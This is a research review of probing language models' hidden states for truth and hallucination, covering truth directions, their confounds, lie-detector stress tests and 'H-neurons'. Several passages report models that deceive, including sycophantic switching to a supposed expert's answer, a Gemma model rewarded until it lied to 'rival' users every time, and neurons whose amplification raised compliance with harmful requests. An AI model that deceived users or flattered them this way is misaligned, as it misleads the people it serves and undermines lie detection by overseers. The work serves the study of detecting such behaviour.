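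Some probes trained on hidden states separate true answers from false ones almost perfectly. It is less clear whether they measure truth or something that coincided with truth in their training data.

### Building and testing a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed a typical procedure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. At each of the model's 32 layers, they recorded the hidden state of the full stop at the end, because the last token can draw on all the earlier ones through attention. They then subtracted the average hidden state and fitted a probe. If $h$ is the resulting list of 4,096 numbers, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

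$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and the weighted sum $w \cdot h$ is the probe's score. The function $\sigma$ turns this score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. The trained weights define the truth direction at that layer.

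With 4,096 weights, a probe can usually fit 1,116 training statements perfectly even if their labels are random. Poulis and colleagues therefore kept the other 478 statements for testing. A random split like this shows that the probe works on more statements of the same kind. A stricter test leaves a whole topic out of training.

Testing every layer and reporting the best one makes a probe look better than it is, unless researchers use separate data to choose the layer. The best layer also depends on the kind of statement. Probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate only in much later layers.

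### Statements a model reads and answers it gives

The probe in this example classifies sentences that the model did not write. Other probes are trained on a model's own answers, marked right or wrong. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes between recording the hidden state just before the model starts its answer and recording it after the model has processed the answer. The formula is the same in both cases.

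Only probes of a model's own answers provide direct evidence about hallucination. A model's hallucinations are falsehoods probable enough for it to generate. Llama would rarely generate the sentence "Paris is in Australia", so a probe that identifies that sentence as false may still miss the errors Llama does make.

Own-answer probes tend to have lower scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on finance questions with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families and found AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79. The probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.73. Reading the hidden state after the answer instead of before it raised the probes' AUROCs by 0.06 to 0.10.

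The study also looked separately at questions on which the model gave the same answer every time. Repeated sampling can't reveal wrong answers to these questions, but the probe did almost as well on them as on the full set of questions. On FinQA, one of the datasets, its AUROC was 0.13 to 0.15 higher than that of the best single measure based on the model's output. This is good evidence that hidden states differ in a decodable way between right and wrong answers that look equally confident from outside. But part of the difference was present before the model began to answer, so the probe may partly detect hard questions, such as those that need several steps of calculation.

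### Early claims and the first objection

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". Since exactly one of these is right, the probabilities that a probe gives them, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for the direction that minimises the average of

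$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The second term stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25.

But the two statements differ in more than their truth. One contains "Yes" and the other "No", and the method removes that difference before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may not be what the model knows, although the method assumes it is.

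In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used statements labeled true or false to train a classifier on language models' hidden states. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers each of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. The title of their paper suggests more than this experiment could show, because the models were reading true and false statements, not lying.

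Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that large enough models represent the truth of statements along a straight line in hidden-state space. They found its direction with a simple probe that subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. Hadas Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). In a long answer, they located the words that contain the answer itself, such as a name, then probed the hidden states at and around those tokens. Position may matter less than this suggests, since *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) compared three positions in and around the answer in 12 models and found similar trends at each.

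In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model trained only to predict text learns to separate true from false statements because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. Detecting a falsehood therefore helps the model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and later began to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions. This explains how a truth direction could arise for text given to a model, but doesn't show that the model would use the direction to check its own answers.

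Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised the first prominent objection in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models". They tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated versions of the statements, and the classifiers failed. A probe for truth should classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" as true.

### How a confound can pass for truth

Poulis and colleagues found a severe case of this failure when they trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false ones above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

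One possible explanation is that early layers mainly register whether a city and a country go together. When they do, a plain statement that the city is in the country is true and its negation is false.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a hidden state consists of only two numbers. One is a weak truth signal, 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other is a stronger association signal, 3 if the city is in the country and −3 if it isn't. Training a probe on plain statements in the way Marks and Tegmark did means subtracting the average for false statements, (−1, −3), from the average for true ones, (1, 3), which gives weights of 2 and 6.

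| Statement | Truth signal | Association signal | Score after training on plain statements | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −3 | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 | −3 | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 3 | 16 | −2 |

The probe trained on plain statements has an AUROC of 1 on them and 0 on the negated ones. Testing it on a thousand more plain statements wouldn't reveal its failure on negated ones. If the probe is trained on all four instead, the association signal averages out to zero among both true and false statements. The weights become 2 for truth and 0 for association, so the probe measures truth alone.

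Now suppose the truth signal is stronger, with a strength of 3 against 1. The probe trained on plain statements then correctly ranks the negated ones, giving true statements a score of 16 and false ones −16. This would account for the change that Poulis and colleagues found in the middle layers. Their measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the second explained more after that.

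Even in a later layer (25), a probe trained on plain statements did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities, though it did well on negated statements and pairs of facts. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise concludes that the separation between true and false statements relies on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

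### Transfer between kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used statements whose truth depends on definitions, observation, logic or a work of fiction, and descriptions of behaviour that people would recognise as ethical or unethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these five kinds generalised well to the other four.

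They then built two sets of what they call lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions and repeated them with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these two sets, barely better than chance.

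This result isn't simply a failure to detect falsehood, because a model that gives up a wrong answer to agree with an expert counts as lying even if its new answer is right. On the expectation-inverted set, the labels are the reverse of truth, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0. The probes had an AUROC of 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth nor expected behaviour consistently.

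Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did well on each. They conclude that models have some general truth directions along with many narrower ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of both. To find the narrower ones, they removed the general directions and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe did well on the kind of truth it was trained on but was close to chance on the others. Because one of the sets reverses truth, the general directions must reflect something more like honesty in context than truth.

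They also found a formula that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of probes trained on two datasets, and $\Sigma$ describes how the hidden states vary in the test data, their similarity is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

A formula that gives the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. If one probe is nearly perfect on the test data, another whose scores closely follow it will also do well, so the result is less surprising than it looks.

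Post-training also seems to affect transfer. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### Truth or the answer the context calls for

In most training data, the true answer is also the one that the context calls for. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to separate the two. The prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading which letter comes next.

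With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. Whichever of them a researcher has in mind, the labels and the fitted probe are identical. With rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing the game until it deceived rivals every time. A final-layer probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value perfectly, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the truth was hidden or missing. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the true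 answer from the prescribed one in the training data.

The prompt states the value, so the successful probe could have been detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe of Gemma-2-9B trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 later, whereas it reached 1.000 by layer 4 when the prompt stated the value. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting something the model had computed. In this version, the model was instructed to deceive and deceived only some of the time.

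von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the same idea to eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. In one test, they told Llama 3.3 70B to answer a sum in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke that rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. On this test, eight of the nine versions had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient right ones. The ninth reached 0.96, but scored 0 on another test, in which the model played a character with a false belief.

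The researchers then added training examples whose instructions demanded a false answer. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three of their confound tests, which was close to guaranteed because they had designed its training data to remove those confounds. Its AUROC of 0.976 on a role-playing test is a better sign. That test used answers about facts denied by characters such as flat-earthers, and both the true and the false answer followed the same instruction to play the character. One of the older probes passed all three confound tests on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 on the role-playing test, so there are probably more confounds to find.

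These experiments mostly involve falsehoods that the model was told to produce or rewarded for producing. Hallucinations usually occur without such pressure, but they have their own confound, because the answers a model gets right are usually also the ones it would judge to be right.

### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, uses models' own answers to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model believes it is. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one right and one wrong answer to each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, and used only cases in which it gave "Yes" or "No" a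 probability of at least 0.7. Lu took the hidden state from the end of the answer, before the model saw this second question.

| | The model judges the answer correct | The model judges the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | Right and endorsed | Right but rejected |
| **The answer is wrong** | Wrong but endorsed | Wrong and rejected |

Probes trained only to detect correct answers should score correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu trained probes on one of two subjects and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes more often scored the endorsed wrong answer higher, with probabilities ranging from 0.57 to 0.87.

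Lu also tried to separate a direction for correctness from one for self-judgement. The self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in every case, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, so it too tended to favour endorsed answers. This might be because a yes-or-no label measures self-judgement only crudely. If a model endorses right answers more firmly than wrong ones, any comparison between them will still partly reflect self-judgement.

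This result is the most important of the group for hallucination because it concerns errors that the models made themselves. If it holds generally, a probe will tend to catch hallucinations that the model would judge false when asked, and miss those it would judge true. But Lu chose cases in which the model's judgement was firmly wrong, so any signal that contributed to that judgement would be misleading there. In ordinary use, the model's judgement is right more often, so a probe that tracks it can still be useful. The finding also fits the weak detection of associated hallucinations, though Lu didn't test whether the errors that the models judged true were of that kind.

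### Hallucinations written to order

Many researchers ask a model to invent hallucinations because this is easier than collecting real ones. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, warns that a detector trained on these examples may learn to recognize text that a model writes when instructed to fabricate.

Marín used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. They are not the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so the study is only indirectly relevant to what happens inside that model. For each question and answer, Marín calculated the direction from the question's embedding to the answer's. A detector measured how closely this direction matched the average for reliable answers. The detector worked fairly well on the dataset it was calibrated on but usually failed on others.

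| AUROC | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogue | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Calibrated on HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Calibrated on TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The average across datasets was 0.50, which is chance. The average directions for the three datasets were almost at right angles to one another.

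For comparison, Marín wrote 142 false answers by hand about finance, medicine and law. One said that the FDIC, which insures bank deposits in the United States, was the "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A single direction separated these from reliable answers with an AUROC of 0.96 and worked almost as well across the three subjects. Marín concludes that the benchmarks contain traces of the instruction to fabricate, while the handwritten answers show a real departure from the topic.

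The warning is sensible, but this comparison doesn't establish it. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the reliable answers and a person wrote all the false ones, so the detector may have learned to tell a model's writing from a person's. People also wrote the false answers in TruthfulQA, so instructions to fabricate can't explain why detectors failed to transfer to or from that dataset. The three datasets also differ in subject and format.

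Marín divides hallucinations into three types. In *unfaithfulness*, the answer ignores a document supplied with the question. In *confabulation*, as Marín uses the word, the answer introduces something foreign to the topic, such as the invented agency. In *factual error*, the answer stays on topic but gets a detail wrong, such as by saying that the FDIC insures deposits up to \$500,000. Marín argues that embeddings can reveal the first two types but not the third, because true and false sentences about deposit insurance use nearly the same words in the same contexts.

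As evidence, Marín reports that the distance between question and answer detected false answers in TruthfulQA no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.478. But the detector in the table reached 0.76 on the same benchmark when calibrated on it, so the false answers did differ from the true ones in some consistent way, though the difference may have been one of style. The argument from shared wording is plausible for embeddings but weaker for hidden states, which can also reflect facts the model has learned.

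Poor results across subjects may also arise simply because scores run higher in one subject than in another. Correct answers in the first subject can then score higher than errors in the second, even when the measure works within each. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several geometric measures on hallucinations from many subjects at once, and a simple normalisation improved their AUROCs by 34 to 40 percentage points. Differences between subjects can't explain the results in Marín's table, since each test there used a single dataset.

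### What a successful probe establishes

A probe that works on new questions shows a decodable difference in the hidden states, at least for questions like those in the test. To show that this is a difference between true and false answers, researchers also have to test the probe on cases where truth doesn't coincide with the obvious alternatives, such as familiarity, obedience and the model's own judgement. Few probes have passed such tests, and those that did had been trained on similar cases. The results from *Confidently Wrong* are the most promising for a model's own answers because they hold among answers the model repeats consistently. But they don't rule out that the probe detects the difficulty of the question or the self-judgement that Lu describes, although it did outperform the models' explicit judgements.

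Even a perfect probe for falsehood would not show that a model produces false answers differently from true ones. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a second model read answers that another model had written from supplied documents. Probes of the second model's hidden states detected unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Differences between tasks account for some of this performance, since the best probe averaged 0.859 within tasks. The second model took no part in producing the answers, so its hidden states can't have recorded how the first model produced them. Likewise, a probe of a model's own hidden states after it answers could succeed because the model has processed the finished answer, as the second model did. Probing before the answer avoids this problem, but the probe may then be responding to the question.

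Researchers have to intervene on a model's hidden states to establish that a truth direction controls its answers. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along their truth directions while it processed right and wrong answers to factual questions. The narrower directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Neither had much effect when the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, which is when it would hallucinate.

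Jayabahu found a similar gap between reading the truth and changing the output. In the fully deceptive Gemma model, one direction recovered the true value perfectly, but pushing along it made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. In a version that merely followed instructions to deceive, the direction learned from allies alone recovered the truth less accurately but changed the model's answers more.

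None of these interventions tested whether a truth direction makes a model abstain. A convincing experiment would start with a direction that ranks right answers the model rejects above wrong answers it endorses. It would then show that shifting the hidden states along that direction makes the model withhold wrong answers more often than correct ones. Lu looked for such a direction in four models and didn't find one that transferred from one subject to the other.

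## Whether some neurons or features are specific to hallucination

The probes in the previous section read whole hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers. A process specific to hallucination might show up in something much smaller, such as a few neurons that become active when a model makes something up. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons, which they call H-neurons, are enough to predict whether its answer is a hallucination.

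These neurons are the units of the MLPs. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

There is good evidence that small sets of neurons predict hallucinations, but much less that they cause them. As with other probes, predicting hallucinations well doesn't establish a cause. Even neurons that help to cause hallucinations may not be the only ones that do, and the sets that researchers have found don't seem to be unique.

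### How Gao and colleagues found the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself.

For each neuron, they calculated a contribution score. If $h_t$ is everything an MLP adds to the hidden state at token $t$, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$, the score is

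$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

where the bars denote length. A neuron that adds a list of length 0.2 to a total of length 10 has a score of 0.02. The score reflects the size of the contribution, but not what it does to the output. The researchers averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens, and separately over the rest of the response.

They then trained a classifier on these averages. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive examples. The answer tokens of correct answers and the surrounding words of both kinds were negative examples, so that the classifier wouldn't choose neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary grammar. Training minimised

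$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The second term, known as an L1 penalty, makes every weight costly and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive weights. On the reported proportions, there are about 160 of them in Mistral-7B and only about nine in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers tested the classifiers on single answers, half of them hallucinations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. NQ contains general questions and BioASQ biomedical ones. The questions in the fourth test were about invented things, for example "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" The figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

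| Accuracy (%) | TriviaQA | NQ | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
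| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On questions about real subjects, classifiers did 7 to 20 percentage points better with H-neurons than with random neurons, even though they had been trained only on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues write that this advantage holds for every model and test, but on questions about invented entities, Llama-3.1-8B's H-neurons did worse than random neurons and worse than guessing. This test differs from the others because a question about a fictitious medicine has no correct answer. The replies that weren't hallucinations were presumably abstentions, so the test measures whether classifiers can use the neurons to tell invented answers from abstentions.

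H-neurons might also be detecting unfamiliar subjects, because the questions that a model always got wrong were probably about more obscure subjects. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) also detected hallucinations from very small sets of neurons, but at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. So such neurons may be responding at least partly to the question.

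### A tendency to comply

Gao and colleagues suspected that H-neurons make a model give users what they seem to want, even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, where 0 switches a neuron off and 1 leaves it unchanged. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed a misleading passage in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request.

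All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor increased. Compliance rose by about 3 percentage points for each unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, gave in to doubtful users more often at first and then less often.

Increasing the activity of any neurons might disturb a model in this way. Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B and confirmed an effect on compliance, but found flaws in the standard ways of measuring it. According to the project's log, *Progress*, compliance was 64.2% with the H-neurons switched off and 70.5% with their activity tripled, but stayed near 66% when the same changes were made to random neurons. The effect is modest, but it seems to depend on which neurons the researcher changes.

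If the same neurons make a model more likely to describe a cat's feathers and to help with a harmful request, they aren't specific to hallucination. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the neurons promote compliance in general. This fits both the view that hallucination is a failure to hold back an answer and Kazei's failure to find a feature that marks hallucination in Qwen. One of Gao and colleagues' four tests is weak support, though. Its prompt instructs the model to answer from a false passage, so a model that "over-complies" is only following instructions.

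Gao and colleagues also argue that H-neurons arise in pretraining. They applied their classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model, and the classifiers detected hallucinations better than chance on all three sets of real questions. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was above 0.86 for both Mistral models. They also ranked all neurons by how much post-training had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, while random neurons would be expected to average 0.5.

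This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists before post-training, as we would expect if hallucination begins with next-token prediction. The evidence about compliance is weaker, because the scaling experiments used post-trained models. Neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects would produce the same result, since Ferrando and colleagues found known-entity features in base models too.

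### Why a sparse classifier chooses arbitrarily

An L1 penalty yields a short list of neurons even when the signal is spread over many. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, but A's activity is 1% greater. To make the right predictions, the classifier needs weights $a$ and $b$ such that $1.01a + b = 2$. It could use either neuron alone or both together. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, while the common alternative, an L2 penalty, adds up their squares.

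| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

All three rows make identical predictions. The L1 penalty is lowest when A gets all the weight, so A becomes an "H-neuron" and B doesn't. The L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is divided almost equally. If B were slightly more active than A on a different sample of questions, the L1 classifier would select B instead. The L1 list therefore doesn't show which neuron matters more in the model, or whether either one does.

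In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this problem in Gemma 3 4B. Their classifiers used four to nine neurons and detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ. The labels are less clean than Gao and colleagues' because a question the model always declined to answer would count as a hallucination. But the main result, that a few neurons can predict errors, held up.

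The lists of neurons were much less reliable. Of the 22 neurons chosen across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When the researchers resampled the TriviaQA data and refitted the classifier, the average overlap between lists was 0.47, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing about six neurons. When they ranked the neurons using an L2 penalty, only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons was in the new top ten, and none of the four NQ neurons was in the new top four.

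The selections weren't random, however. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, and two random lists of that length would almost never share one. One of the four, in layer 16, also appeared on the BioASQ list for MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the classifier samples from a larger group of correlated neurons that carries a signal. They don't claim that the recurring neuron has a special role, since it could be a typical member of the group.

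Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested how many neurons a probe needs to detect hallucination. They gave four models medical questions and trained probes on neurons from a single layer. Carefully selected neurons did better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. Probes on 500 random neurons, out of 11,008 or 14,336 in the layer, had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best result for each model. Gao and colleagues compared their H-neurons only with random sets of the same small size, and careful selection helps most at that size.

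Some of this redundancy may come from the study's design. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets, and Meditron-7B's hallucination rate ranged from 5% on one to 74% on another. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which dataset a question came from, and random neurons may be enough for that. Meditron's AUROC was 0.80 on the pooled questions but only 0.61 and 0.58 within the two largest datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's signal seems more genuine, because its AUROC was 0.86 on the pooled questions and still 0.86 and 0.79 within the same two datasets.

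Some methods can make the lists of neurons more stable. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied false references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They added a small L2 penalty to the classifier's L1 penalty so that correlated neurons could share the weight. They also refitted the classifier on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that it chose more than 60% of the time. This left 30 to 224 of 1.77 million neurons for each part of a reference, such as its title or authors. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed. The procedure reduces the chance of picking neurons by luck, but it can't show that the neurons left out are unimportant.

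### Transfer to other subjects

If H-neurons marked hallucination in general, a classifier trained on one subject should work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this in five models, using general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when they trained and tested on the same subject, but only 0.563 when they tested on a different one. Law and science were a partial exception, since training on either one and testing on the other gave an AUROC of about 0.7.

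Some results were far below chance. In Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so it mostly ranked correct answers above errors. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that hallucination works in opposite ways in the two subjects. But both tasks had only two possible answers. If the model says "yes" too readily about code and "no" too readily about morals, neurons that promote "yes" will predict its errors on code and its correct answers on morals. The test samples were also small, with 66 moral questions for this model.

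It is also doubtful that all of these errors are hallucinations. In the finance task, the model judged whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral, and in the code task, whether a program had a security flaw. A wrong judgement is quite different from an invented birthplace. When Cavus and colleagues transferred classifiers between their three sets of factual questions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, all above chance. The two studies are compatible if H-neurons carry a signal that is shared across factual recall tasks but not across every task that a model can get wrong.

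Poor transfer also doesn't prove that a model hallucinates by different processes in different subjects. Even within one subject, Vaddi and Vaddi's lists overlapped by only 0.47 on average between training runs with different random seeds. In the citation study, probes trained on one part of a reference scored 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but were near chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). A probe for titles is trained only on the hidden states of title tokens, so it may fail on authors' names just because they are a different kind of text.

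### Whether changing the neurons changes the errors

Gao and colleagues' interventions affected compliance, which isn't the same as making factual errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the H-neurons in three models, the hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, and when they tripled the neurons' activity, it fell by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant benefit in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, though some had too few hallucinations for a fair test.

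Cavus and colleagues found that switching off H-neurons in Gemma significantly lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, from 49.6% to 47.2%. They regard this as confirming that H-neurons have causal influence, but if these neurons caused hallucination, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, and the significance test compared the H-neurons with no change, not with the random neurons. The drop may have occurred because the researchers included neurons with negative weights, which are associated with correct answers. It may also have occurred because they scored abstentions as wrong. If switching off the neurons made the model more cautious, its accuracy could fall even as it hallucinated less.

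The citation study is the only one of these in which switching off neurons clearly seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues switched off the title neurons, accuracy for titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8%. Switching off the author neurons raised accuracy for authors from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy for every part of the reference, so generic damage is unlikely to explain these gains. But each test involved only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to about six references. Switching off the neurons for the year and the publication venue made those parts less accurate. The chosen neurons did better than random ones on four of the five parts, a result just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.062$).

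Chen and colleagues rely more on the opposite intervention, in which they quadrupled the activity of the title neurons. Accuracy fell to 4.7% for titles, but also to zero for authors and 2.4% for DOIs, the codes that identify publications. Because the intervention damaged every part of the reference, it shows that the neurons can disrupt the model but is not evidence that they normally produce false titles.

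If H-neurons control compliance, accuracy is a poor measure of their effect. In most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks, the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers, so it could not have abstained even if it had become more cautious.

### Features that seem to match particular errors

A neuron often takes part in many functions, so features might be a better place to look for something specific to hallucination. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) claims that particular features in Gemma-2-9B drive particular kinds of error. It uses sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer and concentrates on layers 23 to 35, where the activity for hallucinations diverged sharply from the average for correct answers.

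They then scored each feature by how much it favoured the wrong answer over the right one. If $s_i$ is the feature's activity, $w_i$ is the direction it adds to the hidden state, and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ are the directions of the two answer tokens, the score is

$$C_i = s_i\, w_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

Suppose a feature has an activity of 8, and each unit of activity raises the wrong token's logit by 0.10 and lowers the right token's by 0.05. Its score is then 8 × 0.15, or 1.2. A probe using the 100 features with the highest average scores had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA, where HaloScope, a detector that uses whole hidden states, reached 0.79. The features therefore predict hallucinations well, but on new data they do hardly better than hidden states.

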